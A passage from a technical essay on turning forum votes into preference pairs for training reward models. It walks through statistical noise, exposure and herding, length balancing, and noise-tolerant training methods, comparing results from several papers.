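$$P(\text{15 to 12 or wider})=1-\frac{2\binom{27}{13}}{2^{27}}\approx 0.70$$

A split of 40 to 12 or wider would occur in only about 1 such pair in 8,000. The same calculation for other scores shows why neither a fixed gap nor a fixed ratio works well at every size:

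| Scores | Gap | Score ratio | Chance of a split at least this wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 69% |
| 15 and 12 | 3 | 1.25 | 70% |
| 20 and 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 40 and 20 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.3% |
| 300 and 280 | 20 | 1.07 | 43% |
| 40 and 12 | 28 | 3.3 | 0.01% |

The significance of a gap between two scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$, depends on its size relative to the square root of their total. A gap of about $2\sqrt{s_1+s_2}$ arises by chance roughly 5% of the time.

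The 70% means that a lead of 15 to 12 is not unusual even when neither reply is better, not that the label has a 70% chance of being wrong. If one reply is better, it is still more likely to be the one in front.

The calculation also treats scores as counts of upvotes, but a Reddit score is upvotes minus downvotes. Scores of 40 and 12 could come from one reply with 140 upvotes and 100 downvotes and another with 112 upvotes and 100 downvotes. With that many votes, chance would produce a gap of 28 or more about 20% of the time, and Reddit doesn't publish the vote totals needed to check for this. Herding also makes wide splits more common. If each voter followed the displayed scores completely, as in the earlier example of two equally good replies, 47% of pairs with a combined score of 52 would split 40 to 12 or wider.

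Tests of this kind can rule out chance as the cause of a wide score gap, but they can't detect systematic error such as unequal exposure. In the example thread, replies A and C scored 40 and 15. If their audiences had been equal, chance would produce a split like that in about one of every 1,000 pairs. The label was still wrong, because 2,000 people saw A and only 300 saw C.

### Whether narrow gaps do harm

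The SHP team at Stanford trained two versions of the language model FLAN-T5-xl on preference pairs from AskCulinary, a cooking subreddit. One version used all the pairs, and the other used only pairs with a score ratio of at least 2, with at most five pairs per post. The version trained on less data was more accurate on test pairs with a ratio below 3.5 and not clearly worse on the rest.

This result suggests that a model can learn to judge close contests better by training on lopsided ones. But the team changed two things at once, and the cap could account for some or all of the gain, since the team itself warns that a model easily overfits when the same comment appears in many pairs. The comparison also covers only one subreddit.

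A larger experiment points the other way. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models for the Chinese company Alibaba on up to 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, without a later-reply rule. To find out whether close scores were a problem, they sorted pairs by the gap between the two scores, trained on each group separately and tested the results on five benchmarks for reward models:

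| Gap in the training pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average of all five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 79.9% | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| 3–5 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 71.3% |
| 6–10 | 85.5% | 73.2% | 71.3% |
| 11 or more | 85.2% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

The model trained on the narrowest gaps scored four to six points lower than the others on RewardBench but two to four points higher on RM-Bench. The four averages were within about one point of each other, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the size of the gap makes no difference. Their study is the cleanest test of this filter because it changes only the gap and its benchmarks don't consist of forum votes.

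The result is compatible with the chance calculation, since random flips mostly leave accuracy intact. Wide gaps may also bring their own errors, because they tend to come from busy questions, where an early answer has had the most readers and herding has had the most votes to influence. A builder who keeps only wide gaps could therefore replace random error with systematic error, though Wang and colleagues didn't measure exposure or herding.

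### Weighting pairs by their votes

Dropping narrow pairs throws away whatever information they contain. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, keep every pair and soften its label instead. In vote-based preference optimization, or VPO, the label for a pair with $v_1$ and $v_2$ votes is a target probability that people prefer the first reply:

$$\theta=\frac{v_1+c}{v_1+v_2+2c}$$

The constant $c$ acts like a few imaginary votes for each side, and Cho and colleagues set it to 1. Votes of 101 and 9 give a target of 0.91, 14 and 9 give 0.60, and 15 and 14 give 0.52. With $d$ for the reward gap, the loss becomes

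$$\mathcal{L}=-\theta\log\sigma(d)-(1-\theta)\log\sigma(-d)$$

For a single pair, the loss is lowest when

$$d=\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}=\log\frac{v_1+c}{v_2+c}$$

So the model learns a reward gap equal to the logarithm of the score ratio, slightly adjusted. The gap is about 2.32 for 101 and 9 votes, and 0.06 for 15 and 14. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the gap has no such limit.

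Because VPO takes the score ratio at face value, it also takes in exposure. A score is roughly the number of viewers $N$ times their approval rate $a$, so, leaving out $c$,

$$\log\frac{S_1}{S_2}=\log\frac{N_1}{N_2}+\log\frac{a_1}{a_2}$$

Approval contributes −0.92 to the score difference between replies A and C, and exposure contributes +1.90. VPO would therefore teach the model to prefer A by 0.98 points, although C's readers liked C more than A's readers liked A.

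The target also barely reflects how much evidence there is. Votes of 300 and 200 give 0.60, and votes of 3 and 2 give 0.57, although chance could easily produce a 3 to 2 lead and is very unlikely to produce a 300 to 200 one. The target is reasonable for estimating how readers divide, but it doesn't test whether one reply is really ahead.

Cho and colleagues tested VPO on SHP, using at most five pairs per post for every method. They applied it to DPO, which trains a chatbot directly on pairs, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the replies with those of the starting model on 805 general prompts. The win rates have a margin of about 1.5 points:

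| Training method | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 55.9% | 32.7% |
| DPO with the same softening for every pair | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| DPO with vote-based targets | 57.1% | 55.4% |

The large gain on LLaMA is measured against ordinary DPO, which had made that model much worse than it was to begin with. Softening every label equally, regardless of the votes, recovered most of the loss, and using the votes added perhaps three points. On Pythia, the gain over ordinary DPO was about one point, which is within the margin of error.

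When Cho and colleagues changed $c$ from 1 to 0.3, Pythia's win rate fell from 57.1% to 49.1%. That change barely alters the targets (for 14 and 9 votes, the target moves from 0.600 to 0.606), so the eight-point drop probably reflects variation between training runs more than the value of $c$. Cho and colleagues also chose $c$ using the same prompts on which they reported the main results.

The VPO paper doesn't compare VPO with simply dropping the close pairs. The winning comments in lopsided SHP pairs were longer on average than those in close pairs, so giving lopsided pairs more influence led the chatbots to write longer replies.

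### What a minimum score removes

A minimum score mainly filters out replies that hardly anyone voted on, but it also makes a ratio rule more reliable. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) kept Stack Exchange posts with at least one pair of answers where one had 30% more upvotes than the other. Without a substantial minimum, a pair with 2 upvotes and 1 upvote would meet that condition.

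A subreddit's size strongly affects its vote totals, so the same minimum score can be strict in one subreddit and trivial in another. A score of 10 may be ordinary in a subreddit with millions of members and exceptional in a small one. This difference in scale led Snell and colleagues to ignore the size of scores.

When both replies must reach the minimum, the filter also removes many of the clearest comparisons. Suppose 300 people see each reply and 6% upvote the better one. If 2% upvote the worse one, it gets 6 votes on average and reaches 10 only about 8% of the time, so a minimum of 10 removes over 90% of these pairs. If 5% upvote the worse one, about 90% of the pairs remain. The minimum makes each score more reliable, but it favors pairs with similar appeal, which are harder to label correctly.

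### Balancing length

In most vote datasets, the longer reply is preferred more often than the shorter one. Length balancing groups pairs by the difference in length between the two replies, then discards pairs at random until the longer and shorter replies are preferred equally often in each group.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested this alone on 100,000 pairs from Hugging Face's Stack Exchange data, where always choosing the longer answer would be right 59.6% of the time. They trained a reward model on the original pairs and another on balanced ones, then used each to train a chatbot:

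| | Original pairs | Balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| Correlation between an answer's length and its reward | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| Average length of the chatbot's answers, in tokens | 257 | 148 |

Balancing did not improve accuracy on held-out votes, but simulated human judges built from OpenAI's models preferred the balanced chatbot's answers 57% of the time. This is better evidence than such judges usually provide, because they tend to favor long answers and the balanced chatbot's answers were shorter. A builder who looked only at held-out votes would have rejected the filter that produced the better chatbot.

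Balancing didn't work on every dataset. On a set of comparisons by paid raters, it left the reward model's accuracy at 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On a set with machine-made labels, the correlation with length hardly fell, from 0.67 to 0.62. Singhal and colleagues suspect that Stack Exchange answers have other features that are easy to learn once length stops being useful.

They also tried adding pairs instead of removing them. Each new pair marked an answer to a question as better than an answer to an unrelated question. On the Stack Exchange data, this raised accuracy to 72.6% and lowered the correlation with length to 0.37. Judges preferred the resulting chatbot 58% of the time, although its answers were as long as before.

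Long answers deserve some of their advantage, since they often take more effort and cover more, but balancing removes that part too. A very large dataset may reduce length bias without balancing. Early in training, Wang and colleagues' models got 82% of held-out pairs right when the preferred answer was longer and 57% when it was shorter. With more data, the first figure held steady while the second kept rising, so the models gradually learned to use features other than length.

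### LitBench: the filters in combination

The fullest test of several filters together is LitBench, the collection of short stories from the subreddit WritingPrompts. Its training pairs come from *WritingPrompts Preferences*, a public set of 265,174 posts with the score and time of each comment. Fein and colleagues filtered them in this order:

1. Keep stories with at least 10 upvotes, at least 50 words and at most 2,048 tokens.
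2. Drop a pair if the gap is less than 25% of the winner's upvotes. A story with 10 upvotes can therefore lose only to one with 14 or more.
3. Apply the later-reply rule.
4. Balance length. The preferred story was the longer one in 65.25% of the pairs that had come this far, so balancing had to discard at least 30% of them.

The filters left 43,827 pairs made from 50,309 stories. Some of these pairs are still weak evidence of preference, because two equally appealing stories with 24 upvotes between them would split those votes 14 to 10 or more unevenly 54% of the time.

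To check whether the filters helped, Fein and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on two larger sets as well. They tested all of them on 2,480 filtered pairs of stories from 2023 onwards:

| | LitBench | Lightly filtered set | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 43,827 | 395,000 | 1.03 million |
| At least 10 upvotes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Filter on the gap | 25% | Yes | Yes, size not stated |
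| Later-reply rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| Length balancing | Yes | No | No |
| Accuracy at which the model levelled off | Above 70% | About 65% | About 70% |

Fein and colleagues plot the accuracy of the small LitBench model but don't give the number in the text, where they say only that the other two levelled off lower. Their headline figure of 78% is for a model with 8 billion parameters, so the gap between 78% and 70% doesn't measure the benefit of filtering.

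A set with 24 times as many pairs still gave a worse model. Adding pairs to the larger sets had stopped improving the results, so more pairs of the same kind would not have closed the gap. But no two columns differ in only one filter, so the results don't isolate the effect of any single filter. The largest set gave results about five points better than the lightly filtered one. The most likely reason is the later-reply rule, since the largest set had no minimum score. The comparison between LitBench and the largest set mixes the effects of balancing, the minimum score and the limits on story length.

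A deeper problem is that the test pairs went through the same filters as LitBench's training pairs. The preferred story in each test pair is always the later one, so a model scores higher if it recognises anything typical of late stories. Only training under the later-reply rule rewarded models for learning this. A model that had learned to favour early stories would score lower even if readers agreed with its choices.

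Length balancing has a similar effect, and it can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model is right about 90% of pairs in which readers preferred the longer story and 50% of the others, while another is right about 74% of both kinds. The second model scores higher on a balanced test, by 74% to 70%, but the first scores higher, by 76% to 74%, on a test where the preferred story is longer 65.25% of the time. Fein and colleagues found that the model trained on the largest set strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. A balanced test penalises that preference, as it should if the preference is a bias, but it can't show how much of the preference is bias.

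Fresh judgments from readers avoid this circularity. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their 8-billion-parameter model to pick the best and the worst. They asked 46 crowdworkers to compare the two, and 10 to 13 people judged each pair. In the 2025 version of the paper, the crowdworkers chose the story the model had picked as best 57% of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41% of the time. The March 2026 version gives 56.4% and 43.6%.

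So the model learned some preferences that readers outside Reddit share. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge on LitBench, did not show this agreement in the same study. The margin is small, though, considering that the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to tell apart. The study also tested only the model trained on the fully filtered data, not one trained on the larger sets, so it is stronger evidence for using votes than for filtering them.

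The published version adds a harder test on five outside benchmarks, which mostly compare edited or machine-written text. LitBench's best model scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Careful filtering of votes on human-written stories therefore didn't produce a model that could judge writing in general.

### Caps, authors and communities

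Without a cap on pairs per post, a few busy threads can supply most of a dataset. A post with 50 comments could supply 1,225 pairs and a post with 5 comments only 10, so the busy post would provide 99% of the total. With a cap of five pairs per post, each would provide half. The cap also limits the damage from one lucky or boosted reply, which could otherwise be the preferred reply in dozens of pairs. It doesn't make any label more accurate, because five pairs drawn at random from a badly ranked thread are as likely to be wrong as the rest.

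Askell and colleagues and the makers of SHP both filtered by author to remove replies that people didn't write or couldn't judge normally. *Judging a book by its cover* (2021), which trained a model to predict the popularity of Reddit posts from their titles, dropped posts that moderators had pinned. This is a sensible way to remove an obvious exposure error, since a pinned post stays at the top of the page regardless of its votes.

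These filters check who wrote a reply but not who voted on it, so removing every known bot author still leaves the votes that bots cast. The filters also miss undeclared AI accounts. Excluding deleted comments could introduce a small bias if people tend to delete replies that others have downvoted.

There is better evidence for choosing votes by community than for most filters. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the model scored 71.7% when trained on pairs from Stack Exchange, 62.3% with pairs from Reddit and 62.8% with pairs from the question-and-answer site Quora. No other choice of votes discussed here made such a large difference. The sites differ in subject, moderation, voting rules and style of reply, so the experiment doesn't show which of these matters.

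Within Stack Exchange, the subject of the questions hardly mattered. Training only on mathematics questions gave an average of 71.6%, compared with 71.9% for training only on Stack Overflow and 71.8% for training only on all the other sites. Giving more weight to Stack Overflow's rarer topics made no difference either.

SHP's makers found, by contrast, that a model trained on cooking questions does poorly at predicting votes on questions about cars. The two findings are compatible because predicting votes in a particular subreddit requires knowing what its members like, whereas the benchmarks measure general skill at telling good answers from bad ones. Neither finding tests a whitelist such as the 50 or so subreddits that Askell and colleagues trusted. Such a test would require training on the excluded subreddits too.

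### Letting another reward model choose the pairs

Some builders check the votes against a reward model. Wang and colleagues, who at first assumed that forum votes were full of errors, discarded every pair in which an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model gave the higher score to the answer with fewer votes. The filter raised the average on Quora from 62.8% to 72.2%, matching Stack Exchange, but added less than one point on Stack Exchange itself. When they enlarged the Stack Exchange set to 2 million pairs and kept only those where two large reward models matched the votes, the gain was still only about one point.

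Wang and colleagues then trained models on the discarded pairs. A model trained on the pairs with the strongest disagreement chose the right reply on RewardBench only 15.8% of the time, so reversing its choices would have scored 84.2%. The discarded labels were therefore consistent with one another but opposite to RewardBench's. They argue that the filter only makes a new model reproduce the old one's choices, and that builders should treat apparently contradictory votes as real preferences.

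The experiment can't fully support that conclusion, because the filter selected these pairs for having labels that opposed the reward model. A model trained on them was bound to learn roughly the reverse of the reward model's preferences. On benchmarks with objectively right or wrong answers, models trained on the discarded pairs picked the correct answer only 35% to 36% of the time. For a developer who wants correct answers, those votes were misleading, whether or not the voters were sincere.

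## Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Some labels will still be wrong after filtering, so noise-tolerant training changes how the reward model learns from the remaining pairs. A developer can soften every label, correct the loss for a known rate of flipped labels, find suspect pairs and flip or drop them, or weight pairs by how much they improve the model's performance on a small trusted set.

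### Softening every label

Label smoothing builds in a fixed doubt, $\alpha$, so that the model has no reason to become ever more certain. If $d$ is the reward gap in favour of the reply marked as preferred, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(d)-\alpha\log\sigma(-d)$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, the target preference is 0.8 instead of 1. The loss is then lowest at a gap of 1.39, so one wrong label can no longer push the gap to an extreme.

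But on average, smoothing has the same effect as a second round of flips, so it doesn't undo the first. In the earlier example, where 80% of readers prefer reply A, flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the reward gap from 1.39 to 0.75. Smoothing with $\alpha=0.2$ then lowers the observed preference from 0.68 to 0.61 and the gap to 0.44. A still ranks first, but the model's estimate of the gap is further from the true value than it would be without smoothing.

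Smoothing is more useful against overconfidence. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, tested it on the 10% of Anthropic's purpose-made comparisons that had the clearest preferences. Without smoothing, the training loss quickly fell to zero as the model learned surface patterns. Smoothing improved the model's performance on held-out pairs.

In Cho and colleagues' test on SHP, which uses real forum votes, softening every label equally improved one chatbot and made the other worse.

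### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Loss correction tries to recover the loss that correct labels would have given. If every label flips with probability $e$, the corrected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{given}}-e\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2e}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{given}}$ is the ordinary loss for the label in the dataset and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reversed}}$ is the loss for the opposite label. With $e=0.2$, the formula becomes $1.33\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{given}}-0.33\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reversed}}$.

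Take the earlier pair in which the model gives one reply a reward of 2.0 and the other 0.5. Suppose the first reply really is better, so 80% of labels favour it:

| Label favours | Share of labels | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first reply | 80% | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| The second reply | 20% | 1.70 | 2.20 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The average corrected loss is 0.20, the same as if every label were right. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result that also covers flips that are more common in one direction.

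The correction makes training less stable because each label has more influence. In the example, the losses for the two possible labels differ by 1.5 before the correction and 2.5 after it. In general, the corrected difference is $d/(1-2e)$, where $d$ is the uncorrected difference and $e$ is the fraction of labels flipped. For the same pair, it would be 7.5 with 40% of labels flipped and 75 with 49%, and at 50% the formula divides by zero.

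More data helps until the flip rate reaches one half. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied ordinary losses, without correction, in a simplified setting where the examples form two clusters and training stops early. With $N$ examples, they guarantee a low error rate if

$$e\le\frac12-C\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

where $C$ is larger when the clusters are more spread out. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 shrinks the required distance from one half about eightfold. At exactly one half, the expected error is also one half, however many examples there are. Im and Li don't give a value for $C$, so a developer can't use the formula to work out how many pairs to collect.

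### When the assumed rate is wrong

Nobody knows the flip rate of forum votes, so a developer has to guess. If the observed preference is $p'$ and the assumed flip rate is $\hat e$, a model that fits the corrected loss learns a preference of

$$\hat p=\frac{p'-\hat e}{1-2\hat e}$$

For a true preference of 0.8 and a true flip rate of 20%, the observed preference is 0.68 and the results are:

| Assumed flip rate | Learned preference | Reward gap |
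|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 35% | 1.10, which is impossible | Grows without limit |

If the assumed rate of wrong labels is too low, some of the damage remains, but a rate that is too high can be much worse. Above 32% in this example, the corrected loss has no lowest point, so the model can always reduce it by widening the gap. This threshold is lower for near-unanimous pairs. If 99% of readers prefer one reply, an assumed rate of 21% is already too high.

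Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss that can't run away like this. Their model predicts the label after a possible flip, not the true preference. Apart from a constant, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\big[(1-e)\,\sigma(d)+e\,\sigma(-d)\big]$$

With $e=0.2$, this loss stays between 0.22 and 1.61, and labels that strongly contradict the model have less influence. If the model scores one reply 5 points higher than the other and the label marks the other as better, the gradient with respect to the score gap has magnitude 0.02, compared with 0.99 under the ordinary loss. This helps when the label is wrong, but if the model has already learned a bias, correct labels that contradict the bias will also have little effect.

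They tested reward models on Anthropic's comparisons and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts whose summaries paid annotators compared. Each reward model picked the best of 20 replies, and GPT-5 compared its choice with the starting model's default reply. The table averages the win rates over both datasets and two language models:

| Training loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
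| Ordinary | 76.0% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| Label smoothing | 76.5% | 71.3% | 63.2% |
| Loss correction | 74.9% | 73.0% | 64.5% |
| New loss | 78.3% | 76.0% | 70.0% |

The new loss helped most when many labels were flipped, but it also gained about two points with the original labels. With no added flips on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI judges, it raised the win rate from 68.9% to 72.5% for one model and from 54.3% to 64.6% for another.

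Wang, Liu and colleagues also prove that assuming too high a flip rate does no harm, as long as the assumed rate is below one half. However, the proof assumes that one reply in each pair is the right choice, with no real disagreement among readers. Suppose readers truly split 80 to 20 and no labels are flipped. If a developer assumes a 20% flip rate, the learned preference is $(0.8-0.2)/0.6=1$, so the model treats the minority's sincere votes as mistakes and predicts that every reader prefers the majority's choice.

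### Finding suspect pairs

A developer can also look for the labels most likely to be wrong, instead of adjusting every label. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic comparisons, using a different random order for each model. For each pair, they subtracted the labelled loser's reward from the labelled winner's and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, so the models tended to score the labelled loser higher even after training on the label.

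They then compared the averages with GPT-4's choices on held-out pairs. Those choices matched the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Models trained only on the lowest-ranked 20% of the training pairs did worse than guessing on the validation set. Reversing those labels and retraining clearly improved the results.

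The results were less clear when they trained on the whole dataset. The reward model trained in the ordinary way scored higher on the original validation labels than the one trained with the suspect labels flipped. The model trained on flipped labels was steadier on labels from GPT-4 and on pairs where GPT-4 and the original annotators agreed. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model had overfitted to errors that also appear in the original validation labels. Chatbots trained with the cleaned-up reward models also handled harmful requests better, but their helpfulness improved less.

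Dropping suspect pairs is more cautious than flipping them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* does this with a method called SelectiveRM, which works on individual replies that have a good-or-bad label:

1. Convert each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, so that similar texts are close together.
2. Match the labelled replies with the model's predictions. A match costs more if the texts differ or if the label and the prediction disagree.
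3. Match only as many replies as the developer believes have correct labels, choosing the cheapest matches overall.
4. Train on the matched replies, then repeat.

A reply with a bad label tends to be hard to match, because the model predicts a different label for similar replies. With 20% of labels flipped, SelectiveRM raised $R^2$ from 0.09 to 0.31 on HelpSteer and from 0.64 to 0.77 on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. $R^2$ is the share of variation in the correct labels that the model explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

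SelectiveRM uses Cleanlab to decide how many labels to leave out. Cleanlab flagged 47.77% of SHP's labels, so SelectiveRM would discard almost half of that dataset. The paper reports tests only on the three datasets where Cleanlab had flagged the fewest labels, and SHP is not one of them.

### Errors that every model has learned

Training ten models on the same data in different orders shows which conclusions depend on the order, but it can't reveal an error that all ten learned from that data.

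In the earlier example, 80% of readers prefer the short reply, but a bonus for length lowers its observed preference to 35%, so 65 out of 100 labels favour the long reply. If the ten models can recognise the pattern, they all learn to give the long reply a reward about 0.6 higher, and they barely disagree.

Flipping labels then makes the data worse. The 35 labels that favour the short reply match what most readers think, but they contradict all ten models, so they look like mistakes. If the developer flips them, all 100 labels favour the long reply. SelectiveRM has the same weakness, because the wrong labels fit the pattern among similar replies and the right ones don't. The SelectiveRM paper acknowledges that the method could fail when errors imitate a genuine pattern.

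Disagreement among the models in an ensemble could expose an error only if some of them hadn't learned it. A developer might train some on votes and others on independent side-by-side judgments, then examine the pairs where the two groups disagree. GPT-4 served as an outside check in the 2024 report, but AI judges often favour long answers too, so their agreement wouldn't rule out a length bias.

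### Learning from a small trusted set

A developer who has some trusted labels can compare the doubtful ones with them. In CleanRM, Pan and colleagues use trusted labels to estimate a separate flip rate for each reply instead of one rate for the whole dataset. Like SelectiveRM, CleanRM works on individual replies labeled good or bad.

One network estimates the chance that a good reply got a bad label, $\mu$, and the chance that a bad reply got a good label, $\nu$. CleanRM uses these estimates to undo the expected effect of flips on each label $r$, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad:

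$$\hat r=\frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

It then adjusts the network until the recovered labels match the trusted labels on similar texts. Finally, it trains the reward model with the corrected loss, using the rates estimated for each reply.

To test this, Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the original labels as the trusted set and corrupted the rest. The chance of a flip depended on how a model trained on the original labels had scored the reply, so some replies were much more likely to have wrong labels than others. The table shows $R^2$ on uncorrupted test labels:

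| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Correction with one flip rate for all replies | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM, with rates for each reply | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Correcting with a single error rate achieved about 54% of CleanRM's gain over ordinary training on HelpSteer, 40% on UltraFeedback and 25% on PKU-SafeRLHF. This is good evidence that correction should allow for uneven error rates, although the errors were simulated. Pan and colleagues leave the extension to pairs for future work.

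Building the trusted set can take a lot of work. For a dataset the size of SHP, people would have to judge about 19,000 pairs again to cover 5%. CleanRM did nearly as well on UltraFeedback with a fifth as many trusted labels, which would reduce the number to about 3,900.

Another approach skips the flip rates and asks which pairs make the model better. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, call this dataweighting:

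1. Give every training pair a weight of 1 and train the reward model.
2. Calculate how a small change in each pair's weight would have changed the trained model's loss on the trusted set.
3. Raise the weights that would reduce this loss and lower the others, but never below zero.
4. Train again with the new weights and repeat.

The training set had 155,577 votes from Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbot replies and choose the better one. The trusted set had 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding, labelled by qualified people or by checking the answers. Weighting the votes lowered the loss on a separate test set of the same kind as the trusted set from 0.663 to 0.557. Guessing would give 0.693. Some of this gain probably came from emphasising votes on technical questions rather than from discounting wrong votes.

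In a test more relevant to forum data, Driss and colleagues mixed the human votes with examples from a set of 10,000 that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or attackers. These examples could make ordinary training worse, especially when they were a large share of the mixture. Weighting restored the model's performance in almost every mixture, and the weights of the flagged examples fell during training.

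They also learned a rule that predicts a pair's weight from its text. The rule has only 4,609 parameters, and it still helped when they applied it to new pairs and to reward models up to 14 times as large. A developer could therefore learn the rule with little compute and apply it to a much bigger dataset. When trusted pairs were scarce, setting aside 250 to choose the weights and adding the rest to the training data worked best.

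The trusted labels must not contain the error that the developer wants to remove. If they are held-out forum votes that favour early replies, data weighting will give more weight to training pairs that also favour early replies.

In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) try to learn weights without trusted labels. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back into English, then favour weights that lead the model to make the same choice for both versions. They reason that a reliable preference shouldn't depend on small changes in the prompt's wording.

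They flipped labels at random, trained chatbots with several methods and had GPT-5.1 compare each chatbot with one from ordinary DPO. The table shows the share of 800 comparisons that each method won, with ties counting as not won:

| Method | TL;DR, 20% flipped | TL;DR, 40% | Anthropic, 20% | Anthropic, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 14.1% | 11.0% | 18.6% | 13.1% |
| Loss correction | 45.4% | 52.4% | 44.5% | 41.4% |
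| Weights learned from trusted labels | 52.8% | 62.6% | 58.9% | 39.0% |
| Weights learned from consistency | 61.6% | 61.1% | 65.1% | 40.6% |

Label smoothing lost more comparisons than it won in every column, while the other methods won more than they lost. With 20% of labels flipped on TL;DR, the consistency method gave correct pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. With 40% flipped on Anthropic's data, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50.

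Checking for consistency is also a poor way to detect systematic errors. Translating the prompt doesn't change the replies, so a model that always favours the longer reply will pick the same reply before and after translation.

### Random flips and the errors in votes

Most of these experiments start with labels from annotators or AI judges and then add artificial errors:

| Work | Source of the labels | Wrong labels in the test |
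|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Annotators and AI judges | Those already present, plus random flips |
| SelectiveRM | Annotators and AI judges | Random flips |
| CleanRM | Annotators and AI judges | Simulated flips, more common for some replies |
| Qu and colleagues | Annotators | Random flips |
| Driss and colleagues | Public votes on Arena | Those already present, plus flagged bot examples |

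Arena's votes are the closest to forum votes, since they come from the public and include real attempts at manipulation. But Arena's visitors compare two replies directly, so neither reply has had longer to collect votes, has a better place on the page or displays a score. The experiment is evidence that weighting can reduce the influence of bots, but it doesn't show whether weighting can correct for unequal exposure or herding.

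A method that handles 20% random flips may fail when 20% of labels are wrong for a common reason. Suppose readers agree on the better reply in each of 100 pairs. In 50 pairs the earlier reply is better, and every label is right. In the other 50 the later reply is better, but the earlier one had more viewers, so 20 of those labels are wrong. The overall error rate is exactly 20%, yet correction at that rate gives the wrong answer for both groups:

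| Better reply | Observed preference for it | Corrected with one rate of 20% | Corrected with the group's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1.0 | 1.33, which is impossible | 1.0 |
| Later | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.0 |

If the model can recognise early replies from their wording, it becomes far too confident when they win and not confident enough when they lose. Correcting each group with its own error rate, 0% and 40%, recovers the truth. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that their loss can also handle uneven rates if the developer assumes a single rate at least as high as any pair's, but this again assumes no real disagreement.

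Both solutions require every pair's error rate to be below one half. A strong enough bias breaks that condition, as in the example where 80% of readers prefer the short reply but its observed preference is only 0.35. Correcting for a 20% error rate turns 0.35 into 0.25, which makes the model more confident in the wrong reply. Data weighting can reduce the influence of such pairs, but it can't reverse their labels because its weights are never negative.

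Estimating separate rates for forum pairs would also require information that these methods don't use. CleanRM predicts flip rates from the text of the prompt and reply, and the transferable rule of Driss and colleagues predicts weights from the text of the pair. Two pairs with nearly identical text would get nearly the same estimate, even if the winner in one was posted five hours before the loser. SHP records the time between the replies, so a developer could add that, but it doesn't record their positions on the page or how many people saw them.

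## Sincere votes for something other than quality

Even if a site could remove every careless, herded and organised vote, and the same readers saw every reply, the remaining votes would still reward things other than quality. For example, a programmer asks why their program refuses to open a secure connection. One reply gives a line of code that switches off the security check, and another explains in ten steps how to install the missing certificate. Readers try the one-line fix, the error disappears, and they upvote that reply. The preference pair correctly records which reply they liked, but it trains a reward model to favour insecure code.

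Readers may also vote for a joke, an opinion they share, a confident tone, a long reply that took effort, or a reply that follows the community's rules. These preferences can outweigh quality, like the bonus for long replies in the earlier example. But the votes are sincere, so there is no flip rate to correct for. A developer who wants something other than these voters' preferences needs other labels, or has to tell the model whose taste each label records.

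### Whether high scores mean correct answers

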